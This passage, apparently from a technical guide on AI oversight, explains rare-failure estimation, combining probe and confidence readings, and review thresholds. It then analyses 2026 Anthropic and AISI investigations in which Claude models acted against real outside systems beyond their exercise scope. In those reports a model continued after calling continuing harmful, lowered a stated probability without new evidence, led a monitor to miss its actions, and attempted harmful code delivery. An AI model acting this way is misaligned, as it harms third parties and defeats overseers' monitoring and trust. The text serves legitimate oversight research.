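This loss gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 to one ten times too high, and infinity to an estimate of zero. Extrapolation beat splitting under this loss because its errors were overestimates, which the loss penalizes less. When Parulekar and Liu penalized both directions about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. Their loss adds a small constant so that an estimate of zero gets a large but finite penalty. Someone auditing for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer extrapolation, provided they know it overestimates.

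A weighted ensemble handles the other common case, a fixed prompt with random sampling. Liu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Start N responses, each with a weight of 1/N, and let the model write a few tokens of each.
2. Group the partial responses by how likely they seem to lead to the event, using the model's activations early on and a score for the event later.
3. Give each group about the same number of responses by copying some and dropping others, and divide the group's total weight equally among them.
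4. Repeat until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of those in which the event occurred.

For example, suppose eight partial responses each have a weight of 1/8, and one promising response is in a group of its own. After the third step, there are four promising responses at 1/32 each and four others at 7/32 each, so the total is still 1. Because each group keeps its total weight and every token comes from the original model, the estimate is right on average however the groups are formed, though poor grouping makes it noisier.

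Liu and colleagues tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, estimating how often a particular opening led to a toxic continuation. Each of 40 runs used 14,336 samples. The last row below is what simple counting with the same number of samples should give:

| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation across runs | Runs that returned zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted SMC (learned proposal) | 0.0000137 | 0.0000431 | 12.5% |
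| LMTailRisk (importance sampling from a steered model) | 0.0000167 | 0.0000372 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 0.0000186 | 0.0000479 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 0.0000125 | 0.0000207 | 5.9% |
| Simple counting (calculated) | 0.0000124 | 0.000029 | 84% |

Liu and colleagues report that the fourth method's mean estimate over 40 runs was within 1% of the reference value of 0.0000124. The match is partly luck, because both numbers are uncertain. The event occurred only 13 times in the roughly one million samples used for the reference value, so that value could easily be off by a quarter, and the mean of the 40 runs is uncertain by about as much. A single run is much less reliable, since the standard deviation across runs is larger than the estimate.

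The improvement over simple counting roughly halved the number of samples needed. Grouping by toxicity score alone did worse than counting. All four methods rarely returned zero, but most of their nonzero estimates must have been too low, with a few very high ones raising the average.

The researchers estimated how often Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to harmful requests. This model is much larger, though still far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. In the three categories they report in detail, the weighted ensemble's estimates were off by 14% to 26%, and those of the two alternatives by 31% to 129%. The harmful answers had probabilities between 1 in 400 and 1 in 26, so the test provides little evidence about failures as rare as one in a million.

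Weighted ensembles had a clearer advantage when the event was redefined after sampling. On another story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference probability from 0.000044 to 0.00029, and reused the old samples. The errors of the two alternatives grew from under 8% to about 60% because their proposals had concentrated on the original event. The three weighted ensembles that used activations had errors of about 2% or less at the new threshold.

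## How should an overseer combine the readings and act on them?

An overseer with a token probability, a probe output and a stated confidence for one case still has to make a single decision, such as whether a person should check it. That decision depends on the readings, on how much they overlap as evidence, and on what each kind of mistake costs. A sensible order of work is:

1. Write down the proposition, and decide whether the target is the model's credence in it, the chance that it is true, or the chance that the model's answer is right.
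2. Take every reading at the same point in the text, and record the prompt, the temperature, the model version and the probe's layer.
3. Convert each reading with a map fitted on similar cases.
4. Attach an interval to each converted reading, by refitting its map on many random resamples of those cases and seeing how far the result moves.
5. Compare the readings. If they are further apart than in nearly all the graded cases, look for the reason first.
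6. Combine the readings, or withhold judgment.

A mistake in the first step is the most dangerous because the later steps can't reveal it. If a probe estimates whether an earlier line of working was wrong, while the stated confidence is about the final answer, their average is meaningless even when both are accurate.

An overseer should withhold judgment when the case is unlike those used to build the maps, for instance because the developer has retrained the model or the subject is new. The overseer should then report the readings separately and explain why they can't be combined, rather than write "50%", which would be a definite and usually wrong claim.

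### Averaging or adding up evidence

Suppose a company has a model write changes to its software, and the overseer wants the probability that a particular change will cause an outage. About 1% of changes do. After conversion, the token probability gives 2%, the probe 10% and the stated confidence 0.5%. If l_1, l_2 and l_3 are the log-odds of these readings and l_0 is the log-odds of the base rate, two obvious rules are

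averaging: ln odds = (l_1 + l_2 + l_3)/3

independent evidence: ln odds = l_0 + (l_1 − l_0) + (l_2 − l_0) + (l_3 − l_0)

The log-odds are −3.89, −2.20 and −5.29, so the first rule gives −3.79, or 2.2%. The second rule uses how far each reading moves the odds from the base rate. The token reading doubles them, the probe multiplies them by 11 and the stated confidence halves them. Together they multiply the odds by 11, which gives 10%. The overseer has to remove the base rate from each reading because each one already includes it. Adding the three log-odds directly would count it three times and give about 1 in 90,000.

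Averaging assumes that all three readings rest on the same evidence and differ only by error. The second rule assumes that each rests on evidence of its own, so that among changes that cause outages, and among those that don't, one reading gives no hint of the others. Most real cases lie between the two. Suppose the k readings are equally informative, and their log-odds follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, with a correlation of r within each group. Bayes' rule then gives

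ln odds = l_0 + w × Σ (l_i − l_0), where w = 1/(1 + (k − 1)r)

| Correlation within each group | Weight on each reading | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 3.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.2% |

The two rules correspond to the two ends of this table. Most of the drop happens at low overlap, so even a modest overlap makes the 10% figure far too high.

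Channels from one model nearly always overlap because they share the same weights, training text and prompt. Ghosh and colleagues found very low correlations between raw readings, but these don't rule out overlap because they may come from noise, and a noisy channel provides little evidence.

Averaging lets an uninformative reading change the estimate. Suppose two good readings each convert to 50% and a third is uninformative, so it converts to the base rate of 1%. Averaging the three in log-odds gives 18%, which is 32 points lower than the average of the two good readings. The second rule correctly ignores the third reading, but it treats the other two as independent and arrives at 99%.

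The second rule is also more sensitive to errors near 0. There is often too little evidence to distinguish a reading as low as 0.5% from 1%. In the software example, replacing 0.5% with 1% raises the average only from 2.2% to 2.8%, but raises the second rule's result from 10% to 18%.

### Weights from outcomes

Nobody has to guess the overlap if enough graded cases exist. A logistic regression on the outcomes estimates the weights directly:

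ln odds = b + w_1 l_1 + w_2 l_2 + w_3 l_3

Averaging is the special case where every weight is 1/3 and b is 0. Treating the readings as independent evidence sets every weight to 1 and b to −2 × l_0, which is 9.2 here. The regression can also take unconverted readings, because its weights and constant then perform the straight-line conversions. A channel with a weight near zero adds little to the others, but it may still be informative on its own.

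At a base rate of 1%, a thousand graded changes include about ten outages, which is too few to estimate four numbers reliably. The overseer can start from equal weights and penalize departures from them, much as Murphy penalized extra offsets for each source of questions. Another option is to deliberately grade extra outages and then correct the constant for the base rate.

Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, used a regression of this kind to merge token probabilities and stated confidence on multiple-choice questions about images. Their main tests covered five open models of at most about 8 billion parameters and two OpenAI models from 2024, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The regression has five inputs:

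- the log-odds of the chosen option's token probability
- the log-odds of the confidence the model states in that option
- the log-odds of an agreement score, e^(−(p − s)²/τ), where p and s are the two readings and τ sets how quickly the score falls as they diverge
- the gap between the two highest token probabilities
- how concentrated the token probabilities are on a few options

No weight can be negative, so a higher value of any input never lowers the estimated chance that the answer is right. That is reasonable for four of the inputs but odd for the agreement score, because agreement can raise the estimate even when two channels agree on a low probability.

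The last step shifts b until the average output equals the model's accuracy. As with a logistic probe, fitting already makes them equal on the cases used for the fit, so the shift only matters for new cases where the model's accuracy is different. Making the shift requires knowing that accuracy.

In all 18 combinations of six of the models and three of the benchmarks, the merged score had a lower expected calibration error than the better single channel, by 0.055 on average. Its AUROC was higher in only 9 of the 18, and the average change was close to zero. With GPT-4o on MMStar, one of the harder benchmarks, the calibration error fell from 0.217 to 0.077, while the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.740 to 0.729.

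The improvement seems to come more from recalibration than from combining the channels. Dang and colleagues compared a score fitted to outcomes with raw readings, and fitting either channel alone might have lowered the calibration error about as much. The AUROC results suggest that the second channel often added little. Anyone testing a combination should compare it with the best single channel after conversion.

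### When to review

Suppose a review costs 1 and prevents a harm that would cost 20. Skipping the review costs 20p on average, where p is the probability of the harm, so a review is worthwhile when 20p is greater than 1, or p is above 5%. In general,

review if p > C/(d × H)

where C is the cost of a review, H is the cost of the harm and d is the share of harms that a review would catch. If reviewers catch only half, the threshold doubles to 10%.

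In the software example, the average of 2.2% implies an expected harm of 0.44, so the overseer should skip the review, whereas the 10% figure implies an expected harm of 2, which is enough to order one. The decisions differ only because the two figures assume different amounts of overlap between the channels. Under the formula above, the combined probability exceeds 5% only if the correlation is below about 0.23, which is unlikely for three channels from one model.

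With fixed costs, only the average probability matters, so an interval that spans the threshold doesn't automatically justify a review. An overseer who knew nothing about the correlation and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely would get probabilities from 2.2% to 10%, averaging about 4%. The expected harm would be 0.8, which is less than the cost of a review.

But a wide interval should change the decision in two situations. One is when the estimate is the middle of an interval on the log-odds scale, because the average probability is then higher than the estimate. Suppose the estimate is 3.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 20%. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale, the average probability is 5.2%, which is high enough to justify a review. With a narrow interval, the average would be close to 3.5%, which is too low to justify one.

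The other arises when an easy further test could show which probability is right. Suppose the probability is either 1% or 9%, and the overseer considers both equally likely. Reviewing has a loss of 1, and skipping the review also has a loss of 1 on average. After the test, the overseer would skip the review at 1% (expected loss 0.2) and order it at 9% (loss 1), for an average of 0.6. The test is therefore worth up to 0.4. If the two possibilities were 1% and 3%, the test would be worth nothing, since the overseer would skip the review either way.

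Some overseers may prefer to review whenever the upper end of the interval passes 5%. That is defensible for irreversible harms. But if upper ends are typically four times the estimates, the rule amounts to a threshold of 1.25% on the estimate, which is right only if the harm is 80 times as bad as a review, instead of 20 times.

An overseer can often act on the raw readings without converting them to probabilities. If a team can review 50 of the day's 1,000 changes, and an outage does about the same harm whichever change causes it, the team should review the 50 with the highest readings. Any increasing conversion leaves that list unchanged, so the overseer should choose the channel that best ranks cases near the cutoff. The overseer needs probabilities when the harms differ in size. For example, the team should review a change with a 2% chance of causing 100 units of harm before one with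 a 10% chance of causing 5 units. The overseer also needs probabilities to decide whether 50 reviews a day is the right number.

### Does a model believe that its situation is real?

The procedure is much harder to complete when the proposition concerns the model's own situation. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models had acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, often while writing that those systems were simulated. Both organizations investigated whether the models believed this. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September, and AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives AISI's measurements.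 Both investigations concentrate on Claude Mythos 5, which is far more capable than the open models used in most research on these readings.

Whether a situation is "real or a test" involves several propositions. A cybersecurity exercise is a test even if it runs on the real internet, and a model can believe both that a company is real and that it agreed to take part. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have believed both. When Anthropic questioned it, it said 89% of the time that its target was a real company and 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system. Asked to divide its probability among three descriptions, it gave an average of 47% to a real company taking part by arrangement, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated real company. Asking only whether things were "real" would have missed the more important belief that the company had agreed to take part.

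A model may also suspect that the exercise is secretly a test of its conduct. In simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its written reasoning in 2% of samples. When they asked it afterward what the exercise was for, it said in 45% of samples that the purpose was at least partly to test alignment. The model may have already suspected this without writing it down, or the question may have prompted the suspicion. Neither figure is a credence, since the model could give that answer 45% of the time by being sure in some samples and not in others, or by being moderately suspicious in all of them.

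The readings of Mythos 5's belief about the internet depended at least as much on context. Anthropic reports these results from the original run and from questions inserted into copies of it:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Actions at which its written reasoning clearly labeled new evidence as real | 1% |
| The same evidence labeled as real by separate copies that saw it piece by piece | 79% |
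| Answers admitting possible effects on real systems, early in the run | up to 88% |
| The same, midway through the run | near 0% |
| The same, after the model had replaced its history with a summary for the second time | 30% to 40% |
| Answers admitting possible harm, ordinary question | 13% |
| The same, when the question was described as a private note | 27% |

The evidence that the internet was real did not disappear and return during the run, so the answers must have depended on something else as well. In one exchange, the model gave a 5% probability that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%, a drop of 0.9 to 1.7 units of log-odds with no new evidence about the target. Under the costs in the earlier example, this revision moves the estimate from exactly at the threshold to below it.

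Most of these figures are shares of sampled answers, so they belong with the token channel, while the 5% is a stated confidence. Anthropic also used two tools that read activations, neither of which produces a probability that one could convert. The first generates a written description of an activation, and the second measures how similar an activation is to those that usually precede a given word. Of 234 actions at which the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, 44 had a description suggesting that it was real. With the second tool, words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a control. Anthropic considers this weak evidence of unspoken doubts, since the first tool can produce false descriptions and the second only scores single words.

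Anthropic's list of methods includes no direct token probabilities for "real" against "simulated" and no linear probe for this belief, so two of the channels are missing or incomplete. Järviniemi and colleagues relied on written reasoning, answers to questions and behavior. Comparing the log-odds of "real" and "simulated" after the same fixed question at many points in the run would also have been useful.

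Even with all three channels, the conversion step would fail because the investigators have no label for the model's credence. They know that the internet was real, but it would have been real whether the model's credence was 0.05 or 0.9. A map fitted on many real and simulated environments would estimate the chance that an environment is real, which the overseer can find out by other means.

A probe has the same problem. If researchers label its training cases by whether the environment was real, the probe may learn to recognize real environments even if the model has not. Labeling cases by the model's answers trains the probe to predict those answers. The best option may be to train it on cases where the model's belief is hardly in doubt, such as when the model is told plainly that it is in a simulation or a live system, and then apply it to ambiguous cases. This assumes the model represents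 the belief the same way in clear and ambiguous cases.

Behavior can't reliably stand in for the missing label, because a model may act the same way even when what it says about its situation changes. At one point in the run, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In AISI's case, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the model's summary of its earlier work to suggest that a person affected by its actions was real and had no part in the exercise. After about four such edits, the model said more often than not, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and out of scope, yet even with 16 edits it continued in every sample.

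These results fit at least two explanations. The model's working belief may have stayed at "simulated" while only its answers changed. Or its credence in "real" may have risen, but the model would have stopped only if nearly certain. A model that goes ahead unless that credence exceeds 0.95 acts the same way at 0.05 and at 0.80. A further test gives the second explanation some support. Anthropic added a line saying outright that the host was on the public internet, and the model then never took the original action, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. But this result also fits the first explanation, because a very explicit statement could have changed a belief that weaker hints had not.

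In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have acted as they did because they believed their targets were part of the simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about belief based only on the models' statements. AISI was more careful in August. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its first technical paper as saying it was uncertain how far the model recognized that its actions affected real people. Given the published readings, an overseer should still withhold judgment about the credence.

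An overseer can act without knowing the model's credence by predicting something that can later be checked, such as whether a run will include an action outside its permitted scope. The model's statements about its situation then become one input among several, weighted by how well they have predicted such actions. Giving them too much weight can be worse than leaving them out. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but about 1% when it could, because it had concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

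The model's belief about whether it is being tested still matters for interpreting test results. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside party in 60% of samples, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. But the newer Claude models also suspected a test of alignment much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not attribute the improvement to better alignment. A cautious overseer might count only the runs in which the model did not suspect such a test. If 100 runs contain no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 3%. If the model suspected a test in 80 of those runs, the bound from the other 20 rises to 14%.

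The bound then depends on how the overseer measures suspicion. For a model with a clean record over 100 runs and the same rates of suspicion as Mythos 5, the 2% rate from written reasoning would leave 98 usable runs and a bound of 3.0%. The 45% rate from direct questions would leave 55 usable runs and a bound of 5.3%. With a review threshold of 5%, the overseer would clear the model only when measuring suspicion from written reasoning.
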